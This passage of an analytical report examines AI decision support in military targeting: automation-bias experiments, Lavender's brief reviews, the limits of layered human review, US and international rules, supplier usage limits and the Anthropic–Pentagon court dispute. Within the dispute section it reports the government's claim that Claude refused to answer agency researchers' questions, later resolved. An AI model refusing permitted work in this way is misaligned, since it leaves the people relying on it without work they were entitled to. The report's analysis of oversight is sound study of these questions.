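The third row is the best measure of automation bias here. The adjustment accounts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain. The raw figure for the cadets is based on only 20 rounds.

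The aversion figures are much harder to interpret. The researchers counted a round as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch. They seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although they write that they looked only at rounds in which it contradicted that answer. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in 45 percent of them, there would be about 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 that the researchers analysed. If rounds with agreement were included, someone who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. The true rate of aversion is probably well below 45 percent.

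The same problem affects the automation bias figures, but here it makes the cadets look worse than they were. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in the practice rounds, roughly 35 percent of the public and 11 percent of the cadets gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Many members of the public may also have had good reason to switch. Their score of 52 percent was close to guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing should usually listen to a well-tested adviser.

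The results also cast doubt on whether these people were deferring to machines in particular. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1 percent of rounds with AI advice and 11.1 percent with human advice. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the small differences are more informative than the rates themselves. A reviewer who defers to software might defer just as easily to a confident colleague.

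Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain why the cadets did better, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72 percent were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent men. Chatbots also became common between the two surveys. The researchers argue that this does not matter because the task requires no technical knowledge. Their argument is reasonable for recognising a wing, but weaker for deciding whether to trust an AI.

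The participants were also cadets taking a survey, so nobody was waiting for their answers and no one died if they were wrong. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an analyst using a targeting system often sees the software's label first. The experiment did not test errors of omission, the kind reported at Minab. Most importantly, the picture and the guide gave participants enough evidence to catch a wrong recommendation in the easier rounds, but a reviewer who has only a record listing a school as a naval building has no such evidence, however well trained.

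### Twenty seconds for each target

Suppose a force has 1,000 proposed targets. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could read a short summary of every target and finish the list in about 5.6 hours. Two hours per target might be enough to find a recent image, trace where the label came from and search public sources for a school, but the list would then take 50 people a full 40-hour week.

Careful review of every detection becomes impossible as the number grows. The Cipher Brief writes that Avengers, a Ukrainian program that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction. Spending two hours on each would take 600 full-time reviewers. A tank in a trench doesn't need two hours, and Ukrainian officials say that people still validate the targets. But a force with such a program must choose which detections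 to examine closely; otherwise the choice will depend on how tired its reviewers are.

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 on Lavender, the system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), Israeli officers early in the war did not have to check thoroughly why the program had chosen a person, or examine the raw intelligence. One officer who had used Lavender said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. This check could catch a woman the software had mistaken for a man, but it would miss a male teacher or nurse wrongly marked as a militant.

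The officer, as quoted by Utrecht University, also said that a human contributed nothing to the process beyond "a stamp of approval". This officer handled dozens of targets a day. Reviewing even 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes, so a shortage of working hours may not explain such short reviews. It seems at least as likely that nobody expected the officer to do more.

The Israeli army rejects this account. It said at the time that analysts had orders to verify targets independently (The Washington Times, 2024). In a statement published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls the claim that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence, and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. It says a trained analyst must identify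 the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the army's and the officer's accounts partly compatible, since in both the software does the first check and a person gives the approval. They differ on what happens in between. The army mostly describes its rules, which armed forces don't always follow, while the officer describes what people did. But the accounts contradict each other on whether staff had to examine the underlying intelligence early in the war. A written procedure might have required it while commanders allowed staff to skip it.

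Kahn and colleagues doubt the officer's figure. In a footnote citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. That would shift responsibility from hurried analysts to their commanders, but it wouldn't necessarily protect civilians. If the rules allow a strike on weak evidence, an analyst may review the target carefully, recognize that the evidence is weak, and still approve the strike.

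The officer's account is specific and first-hand, but it is anonymous and cannot show how long most reviews took. The "stage" the officer described may also have been one of several. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing the time analysts spent on each record and the share of Lavender's suggestions they rejected, even without names or locations.

### Five reviewers and one false record

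The Israeli procedure, like the American one, puts several people between a suggestion and a strike. This helps a great deal if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of five reviewers catches half of all wrong targets. The chance that all five miss a given one is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

so about 3 percent of wrong targets get through. A single reviewer would have missed 50 percent.

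The calculation fails if all five reviewers read the same false record. Suppose half of the wrong records contain a clue that every reviewer notices, such as a photograph of children in the yard, and the rest contain nothing that could reveal the error. Each reviewer still catches half of the wrong targets, but it is the same half, so five reviewers together miss 50 percent, as many as one would alone.

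Real cases probably lie in between. Let *q* be the share of wrong records that contain no clue to the error, and *c* the chance that a reviewer spots the error in a record that does contain one. If *n* reviewers search independently, the share of wrong records that all of them miss is *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*ⁿ*. In each row of the table, a single reviewer catches half of all wrong targets.

| Wrong records with no clue | Chance of spotting an error when there is a clue | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by all five |
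|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 25% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 83% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the share of wrong targets missed below *q*. In the third row, a hundred people reading the same files would still miss 40 percent. One more person who ignored the files, searched maps and business listings, and caught half of the wrong targets that way would cut the share to 20 percent.

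A long chain of approval can also weaken each review. The analyst may expect the lawyer to catch mistakes, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has checked the building's function. Military planners relied on the CIA in a similar way before the Belgrade embassy bombing. If each reviewer in the first row became less careful and caught only 20 percent of wrong targets, five of them would together miss about 33 percent, even if their errors were independent. Two careful reviewers would miss 25 percent.

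The number of approvals a target has received is therefore a poor measure of safety. A count of the separate sources of evidence behind its label, with a record of who checked each one, would be more informative.

### Ways to improve review

The easiest improvement is to show reviewers where each piece of information came from and how old it is. A target record may cite five documents that all repeat one report from 2013. If the screen showed that, reviewers would see one old source instead of five that seem to agree.

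The West Point experiment offers some support for labels of this kind. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. For the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Information about reliability may therefore help mainly those who have learned to use it. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, according to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The review also found that designs work best when they make people verify an output for themselves.

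Even a clear warning can fail if commanders are allowed to ignore it, as CNN's sources said they did before Minab. A military could block approval of a strike on any fixed site with an outdated record until someone confirms from a new source what the site is now used for. A senior officer could override the block in an emergency, but would have to sign a written reason. This would discourage careless overrides while still allowing urgent strikes.

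Another option is to assign someone to argue against each target, as the red teams in the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan were supposed to do. The role lets a junior analyst disagree, which is valuable in an organisation that depends on obedience. But colleagues may stop listening to someone whose job is to object, and an analyst who sees only the target record will miss the same errors as everyone else. The role is most likely to work if the analyst can order a new image, call an aid group and delay a strike on a fixed building until the commander answers the objection. If the analyst never stops a target in several hundred cases, the role has probably become a formality.

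Commanders could also limit the number of targets to what reviewers can handle. The ICRC warns that a faster pace can endanger civilians by preventing thorough analysis, and cites 2016 US Army guidance on "tactical patience", or slowing down to reduce civilian casualties. A limit based on reviewers' time works better than a fixed number of targets. For example, sixty trained reviewers who can each do five hours of careful work a day could review 150 targets a day at two hours each.

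Targets don't all need the same amount of review. An enemy won't wait, so a force that spends too long on every target could lose more of its own people and prolong the war. If 100 of 1,000 targets are buildings in towns, where a mistake is most likely to kill patients or schoolchildren, reviewers could spend two hours on each of those and ten minutes on each of the rest. This would take 350 hours, compared with 2,000 if every target got two hours. The main difficulty is that a false record may put a site in the wrong group, so reviewers should sort targets by location and surroundings, not by military label.

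None of these measures shows how many errors reviewers miss. To find out, a force could plant known errors among the records, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags. Suppose testers add 20 false records to a list of 1,000, and reviewers find 12 of them, or 60 percent. If the reviewers also find six errors that were already in the list, it probably had about ten to begin with, of which about four remain.

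That estimate is rough because the test used only 20 planted errors, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. With 100 planted errors and the same result, the range would narrow to roughly 50 to 70 percent. The planted errors must also be as hard to find as real ones. If testers use records with obvious contradictions, reviewers will score well and still miss a school whose file looks normal.

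Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert, since people tend to check less when a system always seems to be right. Testers should change the types of error often, or staff will learn to recognise the tests instead of the mistakes they contain. Commanders should use poor results to change workloads, training or the information on the screen. If they punish individuals, reviewers may protect their scores by rejecting every doubtful target, including valid ones.

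The test carries a serious risk. If a planted record describes a real school as a barracks, someone could copy that false target into a war plan. Testers should therefore work on a separate copy of the system that cannot send orders to any unit, and delete the planted records afterwards.

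## What governments and AI companies have committed to

An armed force can adopt better reviews without any new law, but it can also drop them, as the Pentagon did with much of its civilian-harm programme. Directives, statutes, international declarations and suppliers' contracts are meant to last longer, but few of them would have required anyone to recheck the school in Minab. Most concern weapons that attack without a person choosing each target, whereas people chose and approved the target at Minab. The rule that applied most directly was the much older duty under the law of war to do everything feasible to verify a target.

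### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It binds the whole US military. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops them and again before it fields them.

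The directive is about weapons, so it does not cover software that only helps staff build a target list. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that people have chosen meets the standard even if a school is at those coordinates. The senior officials' reviews would be the most likely to catch a breach, but they examine a weapon's design and testing, not the records of the sites it will later hit, so neither the standard nor the reviews would have led anyone to the Minab entry.

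The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition. American officials have defended its flexibility because a ship's crew shooting down incoming missiles has less time to think than people planning a bombing raid. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Both criticisms are fair, but even a precise and permanent directive would not cover Maven unless someone extended it to decision support.

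### Orders to use more AI

Two Pentagon documents from 2026 do cover decision support, but their main purpose is to expand its use. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for AI throughout military planning, including the kill chain, and treated slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect AI. It also gave officials 180 days to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

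In March, soon after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. The memo pushed all the military branches to adopt the system by September, according to Air Force Times, which relays a Reuters report. Officials can measure adoption by counting users, but that count does not show how many target records those users recheck. As reported, the orders in both documents concern access and adoption, so they would not have led anyone to recheck old target records.

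Formal status might still make a system safer if the rules for buying software required safeguards. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway. The 2026 budget includes $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. Lugo and Davis traced two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage. At each step they judged whether the official guidance gave the programme office explicit, partial or no support.

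The guidance worked well for general cybersecurity and for building software in separate parts. It gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing where a model came from, deciding when to retrain it and watching for a decline in performance. Controls for human oversight are scattered across supplementary documents instead of being in the plans and reviews an office uses to run a programme. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices have to rely on their own, inconsistent interpretations. They recommend adding a branch for AI to the existing procedure.

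Every office using the procedure must write a test strategy. If human oversight were a standard part of that strategy, testers could load an outdated target record, check whether the warning reached the user's screen and count how many users stopped. An office that follows only the core guidance might never run such a test. The study was based on documents and an invented programme, so it cannot show what the Maven office tested.

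### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. It was the committee's first attempt to regulate these technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

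It is more specific than the directive. As the Arms Control Association explains, people must be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and stop it or take manual control. The system must also record the data and logic it uses to select targets. At the same time, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

Whether these rules would apply to a platform like Maven depends on the final wording. The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would require the defence secretary to classify any "artificial intelligence capability" the department uses, not only weapons, by the human judgement needed to limit risks, including harm to civilians (Sen. Coons's office, 2026). A summary of the bill, *RAIDA One Pager* (Sen. Coons's office, 2026), describes two tiers of risk. But the committee also borrowed from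 Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), whose stated purpose is limited to autonomous weapons. If the final rules had that narrower scope, they would not cover most of the software in the kill chain.

Logs of how a system selected its targets would have been valuable after Minab. They could show whether Maven displayed the warnings that some records were out of date, and when the school entered the target list. They would not have stopped the strike, because logging how the software used a false record does not correct the record.

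The draft would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The false report about the Chinese ship would qualify as a near miss, but it is less certain that Minab would be included. If Maven worked as designed, as Palantir maintains, officials could decide that no system had failed and leave out the deadliest case. Including every strike on a protected site in which staff had used AI would avoid disputes over whether a system had failed.

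The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version has its own reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would track and fix problems from development through operations, so it appears to cover decision support. Like the Senate's repository, it would mainly help prevent later mistakes. The House version would also require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

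A separate House bill comes closest to requiring a recheck. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced it in July 2026. Its text, *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Rep. Beyer's office, 2026), covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous weapons. For the first five years after the bill became law, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt.

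That rule might still have failed to protect the school. The site was probably on an old list, so a commander could say that AI had not generated the target. Even if the target counted as AI-generated, a commander could have complied with the law by confirming that Maven's output matched the old database entry it came from, since that entry was a source that did not use AI. Requiring a recent source independent of the target record, whether or not AI proposed the target, would close both gaps.

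The Senate draft, like the House one, would require the Pentagon to hand over its report on Minab, and it also covers other investigations of civilian harm, according to The Straits Times. Disclosure is the most direct way for Congress to find out whether a rule was broken, because otherwise it would have to wait for officials to talk to reporters.

None of this is law. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill on 14 July, partly over the war in Iran, MeriTalk reports. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Negotiators were working on a final text in October. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to be settled at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the policy bill's future uncertain, with Democrats due to take over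 both chambers. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Declarations and talks between governments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing governments promise, among other things, to train staff to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

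If Bloomberg's sources are right that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, the training the declaration calls for might have led one of them to check the Minab record. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether governments follow it. The public learned about the suspected over-reliance from unnamed officials.

International summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. The first two took place in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not. The texts are not binding, and the summit process does not require governments to report when they fall short.

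Human Rights Watch criticises both the declaration and the summits for going no further than "responsibility", an imprecise word that can obscure what international law already requires. The criticism applies to Minab, because a promise to use AI responsibly is weaker than a duty to verify every target. Governments may also find the promise easier to discuss.

United Nations General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 among governments, campaigners and other groups. Such resolutions do not bind states as treaties do. The Geneva exchanges covered decision support, so they matter more to hospitals than the older and better-known UN talks on autonomous weapons.

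The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty on conventional weapons. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to deal with decision support: add it to those talks, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. They think any of the three can be justified, and ask governments to consider whether a dedicated process is needed. Adding decision support to the existing talks would draw on years of work on human control, but those talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. It might also encourage diplomats to treat a target list as a kind of weapon. A separate process would start later but could deal with questions that autonomous weapons do not raise, such as how old a target record may be.

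Several powerful states oppose new binding rules. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough, and it voted against resolution 79/239. In late 2025, most states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States voted against it.

Minab offers some support for their view that the law is sufficient. The United States already had a duty to verify its targets, so a new treaty repeating that duty would have changed nothing. But the existing rule does not specify what a commander must do when a database marks a record as out of date, and a more detailed rule could. Armies could adopt such a rule themselves, but they could also repeal it.

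### What humanitarian groups ask for

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, want governments to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place. These include reliable data, systems whose output people can trace, and a pace that gives users time to think. The two organizations also want governments to disclose immediately how they use AI in attacks.

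The proposed moratorium would cover decision support, but it might not have saved the school, because staff could have taken the site from the old list and approved it without AI. The ban would also apply to useful software unless governments defined "basis" carefully. It would make little sense to switch off a program that finds a playground and blocks a strike, since that program does not propose targets.

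The law requires only feasible precautions, and armed forces often cite a lack of time. In the same briefing, Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure itself. This argument bears more directly on the case, because in the rush before the war with Iran, commanders could have postponed strikes on the fixed sites that nobody had rechecked.

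The ICRC accepts that software can help commanders weigh all the available information, and it does not ask for a general halt to its use. But it insists that people make the legal judgements, such as whether an object is a lawful target. It urges particular caution with programs that predict events or recommend actions.

This position raises a practical problem for Maven, which also drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to Air Force Times. A lawyer can use a draft and still make the decision, but a busy one may edit the argument without questioning the target's label. If staff had followed the ICRC's advice to compare the output with another source, and that source had been up to date, they would have discovered the school. Armed forces are free to ignore that advice, and the ICRC usually raises its concerns with them in private.

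### The limits that AI companies set

Companies can bind their military customers through contracts and usage policies. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude for most military work but refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions.

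Neither of Anthropic's two limits restricted Claude's reported work inside Maven before the Minab strike, because people approved the targets. The limits also did not require anyone to recheck the school.

OpenAI published its principles for national security work on 8 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". If an officer must approve each strike on a target list, the Pentagon can argue that the decision is not automated, even if approval takes 20 seconds. A quick approval would be less likely to satisfy the limit if it defined a real review, for instance by requiring evidence from outside the target record.

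In 2018, after protests over Project Maven, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. The principles still commit the company to appropriate human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law. That commitment is broad enough to cover decision support, but it is about as vague as the Pentagon's directive and gives military planners no particular reason to recheck a target's file.

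Palantir's position after Minab was that it was not responsible for the data or for finding deficiencies in it, which makes the customer solely responsible for checking. Many officers would agree. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said that a commander would be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer", according to Air Force Times. That is a sound rule for deciding who answers for a strike, but a supplier still has a duty to tell users clearly what its product does not check.

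Suppliers would also struggle to detect a breach. Much military work takes place on classified networks, where a supplier may not see what users ask or what happens next. Even with a full record of requests, it could not tell that a building described as a naval facility was a school. A supplier usually has to learn of a breach from its customer, a whistleblower or a news report.

### Whether a supplier may set limits beyond the law

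The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop its two exceptions. After talks failed, Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. The formal decision followed four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The decision rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

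Anthropic won in court in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could reject the company's terms and buy from someone else, but could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

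On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reached the opposite result under the second law, by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" will compromise a system, whereas the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority held that "any person" could include a supplier with no hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure but considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge believed that this law, too, required malicious intent.

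The Pentagon's case is mainly about reliability, because a force that builds a model into its operations needs to know that the model will work when lives depend on it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed its behaviour.

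Democratic accountability is another argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government that uses force badly, but they have no say over a company's usage policy. If every supplier added its own exceptions, private firms could end up deciding which lawful operations the country could carry out.

Those who defend supplier limits reply that the law often lags behind the technology, and that the developer may know best where a model fails. They argue that a company should be able to refuse to sell its product for a task it considers unsafe, since the customer can buy from another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court in October that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, MeriTalk reports. The officials also argued that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding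 reasons for it.

An unexpected refusal during an operation is dangerous, but if a limit is written into the contract in advance, the military can plan around it or choose another product. This is a reason to let suppliers state their terms openly. However, a contractor may build Claude into a product it sells to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could still depend on Anthropic's terms even if it refused to buy from Anthropic directly.

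OpenAI's published limits complicate both arguments. They appear to cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, which suggests that the Pentagon can work with a supplier that has such limits, unless the contract is more permissive than the summary. OpenAI also published them four months after the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, so that action did not deter every company from stating limits publicly. The appeals court's ruling came later and may be a stronger deterrent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

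The limits in dispute would do little to protect hospitals and schools, because both sides accept decision support in which a person approves the target. A supplier could help far more by documenting what its software does not check and by making the software show the age and source of each target's label. Neither measure would forbid a lawful operation, so the Pentagon's main objection to supplier limits would not apply.

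On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon in November (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By early December the court had not announced a decision, and the Pentagon could continue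 to exclude Claude from its contracts.

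## Whether AI makes mistaken strikes rarer or more common

Governments and companies are setting limits on military AI without knowing whether it makes mistaken strikes rarer or more common. No armed force appears to have published a comparison of strikes planned with and without the software. Both sides of the argument therefore rely heavily on past mistakes and on what the software could do in principle.

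### The argument that AI protects civilians

People make many targeting mistakes even without software. CNA (2018) found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Supporters of military AI argue that many errors happen because nobody connected information the force already had. They say software can connect more of it and give staff more time for checking.

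Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, give the fullest argument that AI could make mistaken strikes rarer, drawing on several thousand incidents. They propose programs that would warn a crew when someone new walks into the target area, or when a building has changed since staff estimated the collateral damage. Another would detect when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one analysts had been following. They think such tools might have helped prevent the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Air Force's inspector general partly blamed that strike on a lack of high-resolution video.

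The point about unconnected information applies well to some cases. American officials had the Kunduz hospital's coordinates, and an analyst had written a remark about the Minab school in a tool that wasn't linked to the official database. The point is less relevant to the girls with sickles, because no database recorded that they were cutting grass. The troops needed to see them more clearly, and software might or might not have helped with that.

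Software can also only connect the data it has. A former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre argues in Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* that armed forces know a great deal about their enemies and very little about civilians. A program that merges ten sources on enemy activity with one old list of clinics will turn up more evidence for suspecting a building than for sparing it. According to the same article, a 2026 AI budget of more than $13 billion includes no money dedicated to protecting civilians. Palantir's newer checks show some progress since 2022, when Lewis and Ilachinski found that militaries were not seeking such tools.

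The claim that time saved by AI is spent checking targets has the least support. Deptula, the retired general who praised Palantir's tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. If software cut the paperwork to one day, commanders could spend a week gathering new evidence and still finish much sooner, but they could also approve more targets or employ fewer people.

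Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 who worked on targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The Pentagon also cut its civilian-harm staff while expanding Maven, so it probably used much of the time saved to speed up targeting.

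As supporters can point out, commanders choose the pace, and a cautious commander could use the same software to check every target more thoroughly. AI could therefore protect civilians, but there is little evidence that armed forces use it that way.

### The argument that AI endangers civilians

Opponents argue that the software makes frequent errors, that its speed leads to more strikes with less scrutiny, and that reviewers defer to it. Detectors make many errors, but people can discard false alarms before a strike, so a detector's error rate doesn't measure how often strikes are mistaken. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that a published success rate can mislead because some systems keep changing as they take in new data. In one hypothetical example from the article, a program begins to treat all ambulances as targets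 after fighters misuse one.

The best evidence that software leads to more strikes comes from Gaza. A Washington Post investigation, cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that Israel used AI to generate new targets after exhausting a list compiled over years. Without the software, the bombing might have slowed. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that the tools produced as many targets in a month as had once taken a year, which left less time to verify each one. But Israel also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, so software cannot explain the whole toll. The essay argues that AI amplified existing failures, and that more accurate software would not by itself reduce the harm.

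The comparison with Iran is weaker. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. But years of advance planning may explain much of that pace.

Reviewers sometimes defer to software, but in the West Point experiment people followed human advisers almost as often. Replacing one colleague with a program may therefore change little, but it is more dangerous to replace several colleagues, each of whom might have objected.

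### A lower error rate can still mean more mistakes

Some of the disagreement comes from whether people measure the error rate or the total number of mistaken strikes. A force that strikes 1,000 targets and gets 1 percent of them wrong makes 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but the force strikes 5,000 targets, it makes 25 mistakes. At 5,000 strikes, the error rate would have to fall below 0.2 percent for the total to fall below 10.

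The force may also make mistakes more often on the extra targets, since planners have usually studied the best-known sites longest. Suppose software halves the error rate for the original 1,000 targets, but the force gets 2 percent of the other 4,000 wrong because it knows less about them. The extra targets would then add 80 errors.

| Campaign | Strikes | Share mistaken | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
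| Without software | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| With software, same targets | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| With software, five times as many equally well-known targets | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 |
| With software, 4,000 extra targets that are less well known | 5,000 | 1.7% | 85 |

In the last row, the software made strikes on the original targets safer, but the error rate for the whole campaign still rose. A fair comparison has to use similar targets, because comparing only the first and last rows could make the software look less accurate than people.

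Viveros Álvarez warns that even a low margin of error could put thousands of civilians at risk if software proposes targets at an unprecedented rate. Law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that AI may produce more targets without making targeting more accurate. They call precision a misleading measure if the overall effect is more violence. Tech Policy Press notes that commanders apply the rule of proportionality to one strike at a time, so it does not limit the total harm to civilians.

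The total number of mistakes can also be misleading. A campaign with 25 mistakes might harm fewer civilians than one with 10 if the extra strikes ended the war sooner or replaced heavy shelling of a town. Supporters of faster targeting would need to show that this had happened, and the published evidence on Iran does not show it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

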